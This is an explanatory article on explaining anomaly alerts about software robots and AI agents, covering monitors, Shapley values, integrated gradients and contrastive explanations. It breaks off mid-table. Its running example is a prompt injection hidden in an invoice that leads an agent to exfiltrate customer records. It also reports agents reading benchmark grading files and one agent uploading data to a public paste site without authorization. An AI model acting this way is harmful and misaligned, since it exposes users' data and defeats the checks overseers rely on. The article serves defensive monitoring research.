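# Explanations and recommended remedies for anomaly alerts about automated workers

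## What an alert with an explanation contains

An anomaly alert is a notice that some activity has departed from its usual pattern. Security teams have long used such alerts to watch people's computer accounts, and companies now also use them for automated workers, meaning software that does work a person would otherwise do, such as paying invoices, answering customers or changing code. The monitor is the system that reads a worker's activity and decides whether to raise an alert. Many monitors output little more than a session's identifier and a number, so whoever receives the alert must find out what the number reflects, whether anything is wrong, and what to do about it. An explained alert reduces this work by adding a readable statement of what triggered it and, in fuller versions, a suspected cause and a remedy, meaning a recommended action.

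The demand for explanations is much older than AI agents. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes an intrusion detector that SRI International, a research institute, developed under a US Navy contract. It lists twelve criteria for judging any such detector, the last of which is that the security officer must be able to learn why the detector raised an alert. Javitz and Valdes argued that false alerts will tend to outnumber true ones, because 99 percent or more of the activity on a typical computer is legitimate, and that an officer who can see the reason for an alert can settle it faster. They accepted that this criterion might rule out some methods, such as factor analysis, which recombine the measurements in ways that are hard to unscramble for the officer.

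An investigator may want to know why the monitor raised the alert, or what went wrong in the worker. Investigators can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

### Workers and the records they leave

The older type of automated worker, the software robot, follows a script. It might open a mailbox every hour, copy the amount and supplier's name from each invoice into an accounting system, and stop with an error when a field is missing. An AI agent does the same job using a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text. The model receives the task and a list of tools, chooses a tool call, reads the result, and chooses again until it outputs a final answer.

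*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with hard-coded online services, but the contrast also applies to office robots. In a hard-coded system, user actions or preset rules fix the parameters of each call, so the calls stay fairly stable. In an agent system, the language model often generates the inputs and outputs of each step. Almost any departure from a robot's script is therefore worth checking, but two sound runs of an agent may differ in their commands, order and length.

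Agents are nonetheless regular enough to profile, at least on fixed tasks. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 77 tasks, three times each, and summarized every run by the commands it executed, the files it accessed and the hosts (machines on the network) it contacted. In 92.2 percent of comparisons, runs of the same task resembled each other more than runs in sets that mixed tasks. The study also found odd behavior that a check on results alone would have missed. Among the tasks on which all three runs passed the tests, the agent carried out unrelated activities in 18 percent and read the benchmark's grading files in 7 percent.

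Operators usually collect metrics (duration, cost, number of calls), logs, and traces, which connect the steps of a run with their inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues consider traces the most important of these for agents. An operator that runs the language model on its own machines can also record internal activations, the numbers the model computes between reading its input and producing a word. In many deployments even the prompts are unavailable, so the monitor in *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order. A network gateway can collect these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

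Bühler and colleagues point out that if an agent runs a helper script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the agent's own log contains only the command that ran the script, not the files it read or where it sent them. Their system instead records network traffic and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) from outside the agent. This choice affects both detection and explanation, because an alert can use only what was recorded.

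### From activity to alert

A normal profile is a record of usual behavior that a monitor compares new activity against. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises operators to build one for each agent from two to four weeks of data. The profile should cover speed, errors and behavior, such as which tools the agent selects and how often it hands a case to a person. The useful measurements depend on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* gives the examples of outgoing email volume for a customer-support agent and the number of commands executed for a coding agent. Profiles also go out of date as the work changes. AWS suggests updating them weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable agents, while Javitz and Valdes halved the weight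 of old data every 30 days.

Consider an agent that processes supplier invoices. Its normal profile holds the mean and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of four measurements. One session looks like this:

| Measurement | Mean | Standard deviation | This session | Standardized deviation | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 12 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer records read | 20 | 10 | 80 | 6 | 36 |
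| Minutes of running time | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside addresses contacted | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

The standardized deviation is the distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation. For the customer records it is (80 − 20) / 10 = 6. The monitor squares the four deviations and adds them up to get the anomaly score:

score = 1² + 6² + 1² + 4² = 54

The threshold, the value above which the monitor raises an alert, is 10. The session scores 54, so the alert goes out.

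The actual cause was an instruction hidden in an invoice, which led the agent to gather customer records and send them to outside addresses. The monitor had no access to this instruction because its only inputs are four totals.

Javitz and Valdes used nearly the same formula. Their score averages the squared deviations instead of summing them, so the invoice session would score 13.5 against a threshold of 2.5, and the outcome would be the same. They also rescaled each measurement by its own history before squaring it, because real data rarely follow the normal curve.

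The threshold depends mostly on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. If the four measurements varied independently and followed the normal curve, about 4 percent of ordinary sessions would score above 10, or 40 false alerts a day in an office that runs 1,000 sessions daily. Neither assumption is likely to hold. For example, sessions with more tool calls usually take longer, so the score partly counts the same thing twice. Javitz and Valdes acknowledged that their score ignored such correlations. They set thresholds from the observed history of scores, attached a false-alarm rate to each alert level, and notified the officer only when the level changed. Newer methods can still produce many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier for agent traces, developed on 35,000 synthetic examples, with a false positive rate of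 66.7 percent on benign data.

### Kinds of monitor

The invoice monitor is a statistical detector, which uses a fixed formula to compare measurements with their usual values. It is comparatively easy to explain because each term of the score corresponds to a named measurement. However, it uses only totals, so it would give the same score to two sessions that made the same calls in a different order.

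An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can take the order of actions into account. Developers train it on normal activity, so it reconstructs normal sessions more accurately than unusual ones, and the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained such a network on 5,752 valid sequences of agent actions, with a second training objective that matched each sequence to its task. The aim was to catch both plans that suit a different task and plans whose steps make no sense together.

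Advani tested the network on sequences into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, where F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of anomalies caught, and 1 is perfect. Three standard outlier detectors, one also a type of autoencoder, scored between 0.53 and 0.69. Advani attributes their low scores to averaging, because each received a single average vector per sequence, in which one bad step is barely detectable. The new network's F1 falls from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more. The network is also harder to explain than the invoice detector, because each step enters it as a vector of numbers, none with a name that a reviewer would recognize. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) also detects anomalies with autoencoders, and passes the flagged logs to language-model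 agents for explanation.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and outputs a score. Wang and colleagues describe a probe called SAPLMA, which estimates whether a language model is hallucinating, or producing text without a basis in fact. Because probes require access to the model's internals, they suit organizations that host their own models.

A language-model monitor reads the activity as text, gives the verdict itself and states its reasons. In Advani's comparison, Gemini Flash 1.5 reached an F1 of 0.95, GPT-4o Mini 0.92 and DeepSeek v3.2 0.85. They took between 557 and 735 milliseconds per sequence, compared with 32 for the autoencoder. GPT-5 wrote the anomalies, so the test measures how well each monitor finds the kinds of errors GPT-5 tends to write. Much stronger monitor models also now exist. Advani also used two sets of failures from outside sources,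 but these contain almost no normal sessions, so they give no false-alarm rate.

Some developers train a language model specifically for monitoring. *TrajAD* (2026) presents one that also locates the step where a run went wrong. In the paper's experiments, general-purpose models did poorly at locating this step.

A language-model monitor may still need a separate method of explanation, even though it delivers its verdict in sentences. Bühler and colleagues caution that its verdicts can vary from one run to the next, that it can miss details, and that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead it, since the model reads that text as part of the record. The reasons it states may also differ from the ones that produced the verdict.

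The types also work together. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes lightweight statistical detectors that select sessions for a second layer to judge and explain in words.

### The parts of an explained alert

A full alert for the invoice session could read as follows.

| Part | Content for the invoice session |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Abnormal: score 54, threshold 10 |
| Evidence | The log entries for 80 record reads and 3 outside addresses |
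| Explanation | It read far too many records and contacted more outside addresses than usual |
| Suspected cause | An instruction hidden in an invoice |
| Remedy | Suspend the agent's access and set the invoice aside |
| Confidence | High that the session was unusual; low on the cause until someone has read the invoice |

The detector and its log provide enough information for the first three rows. The suspected cause requires information from another source, in this case the invoice. An alert that includes a suspected cause should identify that source.

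When a monitor applies fixed rules, the evidence in an alert explains nearly everything. Each alert from the security rules of Bühler and colleagues identifies the rule that matched, the system call, and the process that made it. A reviewer who learns that a certain process opened a private key needs little further explanation. Bühler and colleagues' general rules caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alerts in 50 runs. But such rules only cover acts that somebody thought to forbid. The invoice agent may have had permission to open all 80 records, and its session stood out only in comparison with its usual behavior. The need for such comparisons is a large part of the case for learned monitors, and it is also why their alerts need more explanation.

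Some remedies can start before anyone knows the cause. In the AWS containment procedure, an automated process saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then revokes its credentials, and then notifies the systems that depend on it. The verdict alone is enough to justify these steps. The approach in *TrajAD* also requires the position of the faulty step, so that the agent can go back to that step instead of restarting the whole task. A lasting repair requires knowing the cause, since nobody can remove a hidden instruction, or guard against the next one, without first finding out that it was there.

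As the last row of the table suggests, it makes sense to attach confidence to particular claims rather than to the whole alert. A score of 54 against a threshold of 10 leaves little doubt that the session was unusual, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a hidden instruction or, say, a badly worded request from a manager.

### Explaining the alert and accounting for the event

"It read far too many records" explains the alert, because it refers to a measurement by the detector that contributed 36 of the 54 points. "It obeyed a hidden instruction" describes the event. It covers what the worker did and why, whether or not the monitor used those facts.

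The score would still have been 54 without a hidden instruction if an employee had properly asked the agent to look up the same 80 records and contact the same three addresses, with the other two measurements unchanged. The score could easily have stayed below 10 if the hidden instruction had asked the agent to send one customer's record to one address in an otherwise quiet session, even though the agent would still have obeyed it.

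The instruction did set off the alert, in the sense that the agent would have worked normally without it, and an investigator will want to know about it. But the detector does not respond to the instruction itself. A reviewer who reads that the monitor "caught a hidden instruction" will reasonably expect it to catch the next one, and will be falsely reassured when it raises no alert. If the reviewer knows only about the 80 records, however, they may cap record reads and leave the invoice in the queue.

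*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022), on anomaly detection in general, describes a similar division of labor in which an algorithm turns the prediction into an explanation and a person turns the explanation into a diagnosis.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the monitor, correct if it matches what happened in the world, and plausible if it convinces a reader. The terms "faithful" and "plausible" come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.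 Faithfulness also differs from correctness, and Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the true grounds for an answer, which do not depend on how the model reached it.

In the invoice case, the explanation "it read 80 customer records" is faithful to the detector and, if the log is accurate, correct. If a logging fault had counted each of 20 reads four times, the explanation would still be faithful but false. "It obeyed a hidden instruction" is correct but not faithful to this detector, though it might be faithful to a language-model monitor that had read the invoice. "It was clearing the month-end backlog" is neither correct nor faithful, but a busy reviewer may well find it the most plausible of the three, because a backlog would explain the extra records and the longer run.

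According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. Their example is a text generator trained on written explanations to explain another model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles those explanations but does not guarantee that the text matches the other model's actual process. Readers cannot judge that match from the wording, so researchers have developed formal tests of faithfulness.

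A recent incident shows how much the two answers can differ. Bühler and colleagues describe one of the cases of misaligned agent actions that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026. An agent that had already retrieved the correct data uploaded it to a public paste service without authorization, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. If a network monitor had flagged the unfamiliar host, "it contacted a public paste site" would faithfully explain the alert and justify blocking the site. But it would not lead anyone to the citation tool, where the repair has to start.

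## Finding which measurements raised the score

The invoice session's score of 54 was the sum of 1 for tool calls, 36 for customer records, 1 for running time and 16 for outside addresses. These numbers are enough to explain the alert. Customer records account for two thirds of the score and outside addresses for 30 percent, so a readable alert can mention only those two. Researchers call this kind of division of a score among its inputs an attribution. This one is certain to be faithful because it consists of the same terms the monitor added.

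In most learned detectors, the effect of one measurement depends on the others, so the score is not a sum of separate terms. An isolation forest, for example, splits the data at random values of random measurements and gives a high score to sessions that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder mixes all the measurements when it compresses them. As a result, 80 record reads may raise the score a great deal in a session with 10 tool calls and hardly at all in one with 100. Dividing the score among the measurements therefore requires a rule for sharing out their joint effects.

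### Shapley values

The most common rule is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the measurements, and the winnings are the difference between the session's score and the score of a reference point, a "normal" input chosen for comparison. The calculation starts from the reference point and replaces its measurements one at a time with the session's, recording how much each replacement changes the score. The change can depend on the order of the replacements, so each measurement's share is its average change over all possible orders.

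Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, give a formula equivalent to this one for the share φᵢ of measurement i:

φᵢ = (1/M) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|)

Here M is the number of measurements, and the sum runs over every set S of measurements that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the detector's score when the measurements in S have the session's values and all others have the reference values. C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of sets that leave out i and have as many members as S. The formula averages the effect of i over all sets of each size, then averages the results across sizes.

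In the invoice example, the reference point is the mean session. Raising customer records from 20 to 80 adds 36 to the score no matter which other measurements have already changed, so the Shapley value of customer records is 36. The four Shapley values are 1, 36, 1 and 16, the same as the terms of the score. In general, the values add up to the difference between the session's score and the reference score, and a measurement that never affects the score has a value of zero.

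An exact calculation has to cover every combination of measurements. There are 16 combinations for the four invoice measurements, but more than two trillion for the 41 features of KDD Cup 1999, a collection of simulated network intrusions. Developers therefore usually rely on SHAP, a family of methods that includes faster approximations.

### The choice of a reference point

The mean session is a peculiar thing to compare with, because its score is 0 and hardly any real session scores that low. Each squared standardized deviation averages 1 over normal sessions, so the average normal session scores 4. Taking this average as the starting point, with normal sessions supplying the values of the measurements outside S, changes the Shapley values as follows:

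| Measurement | Against the mean session | Against the average over normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 0 |
| Customer records read | 36 | 35 |
| Minutes of running time | 1 | 0 |
| Outside addresses contacted | 16 | 15 |
| Total | 54 | 50 |

Both columns describe the detector accurately. The 1 for tool calls means the session made more calls than the mean session, and the 0 means its call count added no more to the score than call counts ordinarily do. The zeros are probably more useful to a busy reviewer. Values in the right-hand column can also be negative. A session that took exactly six minutes would get −1 for running time, because its running time was closer to the mean than those of normal sessions usually are.

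In practice, developers estimate this average from a sample of past data, and the choice of sample can affect the explanation. Idé and Abe trained a model to predict house prices in Boston and computed Shapley values for one outlier ten times, each time with a different sample of 100 records. For the number of rooms, the standard deviation across the ten samples was larger than the Shapley value itself. Larger samples, such as 200 records, gave similar results. An alert that cites Shapley values should therefore show what the detector's output was compared with, and the operator should keep the sample so that others can reproduce the figures.

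Replacing measurements one at a time also causes problems when they depend on one another, because it produces combinations that never occur in real work, such as 80 record reads in a session with no tool calls. The detector's training data included no such sessions, so its scores for them may mean very little, yet they count fully toward the average.

### When reconstruction error points to the wrong measurement

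An autoencoder's score can also be broken down by measurement, because it is usually the sum of the squared differences between each measurement and its reconstructed value. An alert could therefore list the largest differences. But the network reconstructs each measurement from all of them together, so an odd value in one can cause a reconstruction error in another.

In a simple example, a small autoencoder receives only tool calls and running time, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean. In normal sessions the two rise and fall together. The network keeps only a session's position along the direction (1, 1), so it reconstructs both values as their average. One session makes 36 tool calls, which is 6 standard deviations above the mean, in the mean running time of six minutes. The input is therefore (6, 0) and the reconstruction is (3, 3). The squared errors are (6 − 3)² = 9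 and (0 − 3)² = 9. An alert that listed these errors would attribute the anomaly equally to both measurements, although only the number of tool calls was unusual.

Shapley values of the total error can put this right. For a session with values (a, b), the total error works out as (a − b)² / 2, which is 18 here. With the mean session as the reference point, raising the tool calls from 0 to 6 adds 18, and the running time adds nothing because it is the same in both sessions. Averaging over normal sessions gives the same answer. Other reference points give different ones:

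| Reference session | Standardized values | Share of tool calls | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 calls in 6 minutes | (0, 0) | 18 | 0 |
| 24 calls in 12 minutes | (3, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| 36 calls in 18 minutes | (6, 6) | 0 | 18 |

All three reference sessions have a reconstruction error of zero, so the detector gives no reason to prefer one of them. The last row would be the best guide if the session had really lasted 18 minutes and a faulty clock had recorded six, but the detector would still receive the same input, (6, 0). Its score depends only on the gap between the two measurements, so the most faithful explanation in words is "too many calls for the running time". Explaining the event also requires finding out which measurement went wrong, and that takes evidence from outside the detector.

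Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, proposed a method that shows such connections. As far as they knew, it was the first to explain an autoencoder's anomalies without access to the network's internals. The method ranks the features by reconstruction error and keeps those with the largest errors, enough to cover a chosen share of the total (80 percent in the version shown to experts). It then applies SHAP to each of these features' reconstructed values separately, to find how the other features affected it. Features that pushed the reconstruction away from the actual value are called contributing, and those that pushed it towards the actual value are called offsetting.

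Their example is a drug-abuse detector that flags a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The amount is 1 on the network's scale, but the network reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient is 30, has no other illness and received his last prescription five days earlier. These three features contribute to the anomaly because they led the network to expect a small amount. He was also in a car accident recently, which is an offsetting feature because it raised the expected amount. A reviewer can learn more from these features than from knowing only that the amount was unusual, and the accident may be a reason to close the case.

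In the small autoencoder, the method would attribute the shorter-than-expected running time to the large number of tool calls. It would give the running time no share of the error in tool calls, because the running time equals its reference value. Yet this ordinary running time does lower the expected number of calls.

Antwarg and colleagues checked the method on artificial data in which one feature, X5, was always the sum of X1 and X2. They built autoencoders by hand that reproduced this relation perfectly, and created anomalies by overwriting X5, or a similar feature X6, with a random number. The large error sometimes appeared in a different feature from the one they changed. In a network that computed X1 as X5 − X2, changing X5 produced the error in X1, and in another network it produced the error in X2. Yet the features with large errors and the features that SHAP added to explain them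 nearly always formed the expected set, X1, X2 and X5. In seven of 5,000 anomalies, the method missed one feature, and these failures disappeared when the researchers enlarged the sample that SHAP used for comparison.

This is good evidence that the method finds the relation that broke. The test counted any answer with the right three features as a success, so the method did not have to single out X5. That standard is fair for explaining the alert, because the network responds to the broken relation, but someone who has to repair X5 is still left with three candidates.

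The researchers also applied SHAP to the total error, as in the table above. In most cases the features with the highest SHAP values also had the largest reconstruction errors, so mistakes like the one in the small autoencoder may be fairly uncommon in their data. They preferred the separate explanations because these show how the features are connected. But the alert depends on the total, so SHAP values for the total explain more directly why the monitor fired.

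Antwarg and colleagues also gave experts at a car manufacturer the 114 most anomalous of 15,000 warranty claims, along with their explanations. The four experts they interviewed said the explanations showed them where to begin, especially with complicated claims. For over 85 percent of the claims, the first one to three features explained the anomaly. No group worked without explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations helped. A check on the KDD data gave a mixed result, since replacing the values cited in the explanations with averages slightly raised the mean anomaly score instead of lowering it. An average value may not fit the rest of the record, just as a typical number of tool calls would look odd in an 18-minute session.

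### Integrated gradients from a normal session

If a detector is a neural network whose internals are available, its gradient offers another way to divide the score. The gradient measures how quickly the score changes when each measurement changes slightly. The gradient at the session itself can mislead, because many detectors output a number between 0 and 1 that levels off for extreme inputs. The most abnormal sessions may therefore have gradients close to zero.

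Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this by following a straight line from the reference point r to the session x and averaging the slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point r + α(x − r)) dα

Here f is the detector's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the session. For the customer records in the invoice example, the slope of the squared deviation rises evenly from 0 to 12 along the line. Its average is 6, and multiplying by the distance of 6 gives 36, the same as the Shapley value. Idé and Abe prove that, up to second-order terms, Shapley values match integrated gradients averaged over the normal data. The two values agree here because the invoice score has no higher-order terms.

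*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, by Sipple and Youssef, recommends integrated gradients for explaining anomalies and adds a way to choose the reference point from real observations. The method takes training data that the detector rates as almost certainly normal, groups similar observations, and keeps a few from each group. Each anomaly is then compared with the nearest observation kept. The grouping matters because equipment has several normal states, such as heating and cooling. An invoice agent could have similar groups, such as ordinary days and the end of the month, so a busy month-end session would be compared with another month-end session.

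Sipple and Youssef argue that the nearest normal point gives the simplest explanation. They also prove that two reference points very close together give nearly the same attribution if the detector rates them equally and they are equally far from the anomaly. The proof does not cover reference points in different groups. In their illustration, two groups are equally far from an anomaly, and switching the reference point from one group to the other moves all the attribution from one measurement to the other. In the small autoencoder, the nearest normal point to (6, 0) is (3, 3). Integrated gradients from that point give 9 and 9, which match the plain reconstruction errors, while integrated gradients from the mean session give 18 and 0.

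To compare methods, Sipple and Youssef defined a measure called attribution error. Technicians mark the measurements they consider relevant to a fault. Each marked measurement gets an equal share of a total blame of 1, and the rest get none. The attribution error is the average absolute difference, over all measurements, between this blame and the blame the method assigns. One test used 448 observations from a small aircraft whose fuel pump partially failed in flight, and the other used 406 from a ventilation device with a faulty temperature sensor. Sipple and Youssef compared integrated gradients with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the detector's output around the anomaly.

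| Data | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | No blame at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 16 measurements | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Ventilation device, 12 measurements | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |

Integrated gradients had significantly lower errors than the alternatives on both. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the definition of the error. An explanation that blamed nothing would miss a total blame of 1, so its error would be 1 divided by the number of measurements. This division is the main reason the percentages look small. If the blame from integrated gradients adds up to about 1, an error of 6.0 percent over 16 measurements means that nearly half of the blame was misplaced. Some of that error may come from the labels, because the technicians found it impractical to weight the measurements and gave them all equal shares.

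The measure is also limited because the labels record which measurements a technician would use to diagnose the fault. A low error shows that the attribution identifies the right measurements for diagnosis, but not that those measurements raised the detector's score. If the detector for the ventilation device had reacted mainly to a hot-water valve that the technicians did not mark, an attribution that reported this accurately would have a high error, while one that repeated the technicians' labels would have none.

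### Attributions that ignore the deviation

Some monitors predict one measurement from the others and raise an alert when the actual value is far from the prediction. In *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2021), Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues studied one that predicts a building's energy consumption from many sensor readings. They argued that Shapley values and LIME explain the prediction, but the reader of an alert wants to know why the actual value differs from it. Idé and Abe later proved that Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME are all "deviation-agnostic" in this sense.

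Suppose a monitor predicts the invoice agent's running time as 0.25 minutes per tool call plus 0.15 minutes per customer record. Two sessions each have 16 calls and 40 records, so the prediction for both is 10 minutes. One takes 3.5 minutes, which is 6.5 minutes less than predicted, and the other takes 16.5 minutes, which is 6.5 minutes more. The table compares three explanations, and the Shapley values use the usual 12 calls and 20 records as their reference point.

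| Explanation | Session of 3.5 minutes | Session of 16.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, prediction minus actual time | Calls 1, records 3 | Calls 1, records 3 |
| Shapley values, square of that difference | Calls 9, records 27 | Calls −17, records −51 |
| Likelihood compensation | 8 fewer calls, 30 fewer records | 8 more calls, 30 more records |

The first row is the same for both sessions, and would be the same for a session that took exactly 10 minutes and raised no alert. This is because a Shapley value is calculated from differences between outputs, and the actual time is a constant that cancels out of each difference. The actual time doesn't affect integrated gradients either, because subtracting a constant does not change a slope. In LIME, it changes only the intercept of the linear model.

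The proofs cover the prediction and its plain difference from the actual value, but not the squared difference that many anomaly scores use. The second row shows that squaring changes the result. For the fast session, the heavy workload makes the short time more surprising, so both values are positive. For the slow session, the workload partly accounts for the long time, so both are negative. The objection is therefore to explaining the wrong quantity, and a developer can often meet it by explaining the anomaly score itself. It applies more strongly to the method of Antwarg and colleagues, which computes SHAP values for the reconstructed value and uses the error only to select and sort the features.

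Idé and colleagues' own solution is likelihood compensation. It looks for a small correction to the inputs that would have made the actual value likely. If x is the vector of inputs, y the actual value and f(x) the prediction, the method looks for the corrections δ that minimize

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

The first term is small when the prediction from the corrected inputs is close to the actual value, and σ is the typical size of the prediction error. The other two terms penalize large corrections, and the last one also sets minor corrections to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. The developer chooses the weights λ and ν. In the example, with inputs measured in standard deviations and almost no penalty, the slow session gets a correction of 8 more calls and 30 more records. The model predicts 16.5 minutes for a session with 24 calls and 70 records.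 The correction is therefore close to a description of what would have cleared the alert.

The correction has a direction and familiar units, which makes it easier to read than a share of a score. But the method always attributes the deviation to the inputs. If the clock was wrong and the session took 10 minutes, a correction that adds 30 records is misleading. Idé and Abe accept that the problem is ill-posed when the recorded value is badly wrong. The method also requires a monitor that predicts one value from others, so it does not apply directly to the invoice monitor, which only compares four measurements with their means.

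Idé and Abe tested how much the choice of method matters. For the five most anomalous cases in each of three public datasets, two on house prices and one on diabetes, they compared the quarter of features each method ranked as most important with the quarter chosen by likelihood compensation. On average, LIME matched 80 to 100 percent of those features, integrated gradients from a single reference point matched 80 to 90 percent, and Shapley values matched 67 to 80 percent. The methods disagreed more about direction. In the data on Californian house prices, LIME and integrated gradients gave the same sign as likelihood compensation for only 48 percent of the features. These figures measure agreement with likelihood compensation and do not show which method is right. They suggest that the methods would often direct a reviewer to similar features, but that judgments of "too high" or "too low"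 need more care.

Plain standardized deviations did much worse, with a match of 20 to 30 percent. For example, one Californian district had unusually large households, but every other method gave household size almost no weight because the model's price predictions barely depended on it. The invoice monitor can use standardized deviations as its explanation because they make up its score. If a developer attached the same list to a different detector, it would describe what was unusual about the session, which might have little to do with the alert.

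### Attribution for software robots

The results so far come from warranty claims, network intrusions, machinery and house prices. Aleksandrova, Radev and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to software robots in *Hierarchical Anomaly Detection and SHAP-Based Root-Cause Attribution for Robotic Process Automation Workflows*. They note that most monitors summarize a robot's log by run, which makes it hard to tell trouble in the robot's environment from a fault in the process it follows. For instance, a slow server and a badly designed step can both produce a long run.

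Their system has two tiers of detectors. The run-level tier uses an isolation forest and an autoencoder to detect anomalies in whole runs. The process-level tier uses standardized deviations to find unusual durations and a sequence autoencoder to find unusual patterns of steps. A further layer combines the two tiers' results into one of four diagnostic states, called Normal, Environment Stress, Latent Logic Issue and Systemic Failure. Judging by the names, the middle two apply when only one tier reports an anomaly, and Systemic Failure applies when both do.

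SHAP then identifies the main drivers of each anomaly. The system uses these to calculate an External Influence Index, which separates the contribution of external factors from that of patterns within the process. The index is attractive because it turns a list of technical features into something an operations team can act on. Alerts with a high value would go to whoever runs the servers and applications, and those with a low value to whoever maintains the robot's script.

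Aleksandrova and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 synthetic runs with injected anomalies. The best models reached a ROC-AUC of nearly 0.96, meaning a randomly chosen anomaly would score higher than a randomly chosen normal run about 96 percent of the time. The two process-level detectors agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.55, and the researchers conclude that the detectors capture related but not identical patterns. They then ran a pilot on 325 runs of a real university process, where nobody had recorded which runs were faulty or why. They report that the system found consistent anomaly patterns and that the index can identify the source of an anomaly.

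The first of these results supports the detectors, at least for the kinds of faults that the researchers injected. None of the figures measures whether the explanations are correct. The ROC-AUC of 0.96 depends only on the scores, so it would be the same if SHAP had named the wrong features in every alert. The correlation only compares two detectors. The pilot can show that the system runs on real logs and produces plausible and stable output, but it cannot show that the index identified any of the true causes, because there is no record of them.

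The synthetic runs offer a better way to test whether the index is correct. Whoever injects an anomaly knows whether it imitates a slow server or a faulty step, and could check whether the index rises for the servers and falls for the steps. Checking whether the SHAP values are faithful to the detectors would require a separate test, in which the named features are changed and the score is observed.

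The choice of reference point could also affect such an index. The simplest version would be the percentage of the total attribution on external features. Suppose that, in the small autoencoder from earlier, running time counts as external, because it depends on the servers, and tool calls count as internal. The session with 36 calls in six minutes would then have an index of 0, 50 or 100 percent, depending on which of the three normal sessions was the reference point. Changing the reference point would send the alert to a different team, although neither the session nor the detector had changed.

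SHAP values divide a score among measurements but don't show which event caused which, so they don't provide the "root-cause attribution" named in the study's title. If a slow server causes timeouts and the timeouts cause retries, all three may get a share of the score. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) tries to address this by first estimating the causal relations between the variables and the prediction error, then using them to simulate errors and calculating Shapley values from the simulations. The method outperformed existing attribution methods in the paper's experiments, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the causal relations it estimates.

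Real records of what went wrong, such as support tickets, would be a stronger test than simulations. In a master's thesis on a bank's software robots, Haukilintu (2022) tried to connect log entries with technical support tickets, but could not show that the algorithm could detect a link. He suspected that a better log format would have improved the results.

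## Finding what would have kept the alert from firing

The invoice session would have set off the alert even with a normal number of customer record reads. Customer records account for 36 of the session's 54 points, but with 20 reads instead of 80, it would still have scored 18, above the threshold of 10. Shapley values divide up the score without showing which changes would have brought it below the threshold.

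### Contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons

A contrastive explanation is a set of measurements that, if changed together, would have kept the alert from firing, when changing only some of them would not have been enough. The invoice formula makes these sets easy to find. Each measurement adds the fewest points at its mean, so if moving a measurement to its mean does not stop the alert, moving it to any other value won't either.

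| Measurements moved to their means | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | Yes |
| Customer records | 18 | Yes |
| Outside addresses | 38 | Yes |
| Tool calls and running time | 52 | Yes |
| Customer records and outside addresses | 2 | No |

The only contrastive explanation is therefore the pair of customer records and outside addresses.

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of measurements that keeps the alert firing whatever values the others take. The 80 record reads add 36 points, and no other measurement can subtract any, so customer records are a sufficient reason by themselves. Outside addresses, which add 16 points, are another, so changing only one of the two does not stop the alert.

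A set of changes can stop the alert only if it alters at least one measurement in every sufficient reason. If the changes miss a reason, all the measurements in that reason keep their values, and by definition the alert still fires. Conversely, if no change to a given set of measurements can stop the alert, the measurements outside that set must contain a sufficient reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this for machine-learning models in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, building on work from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems. They also reported a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP explanations.

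The two can still differ, because contrastive explanations depend on the threshold and the Shapley values of the score do not. Suppose the operator had chosen a higher threshold for the same session:

| Threshold | Sufficient reasons | What would have prevented the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Records alone; addresses alone | Changing both |
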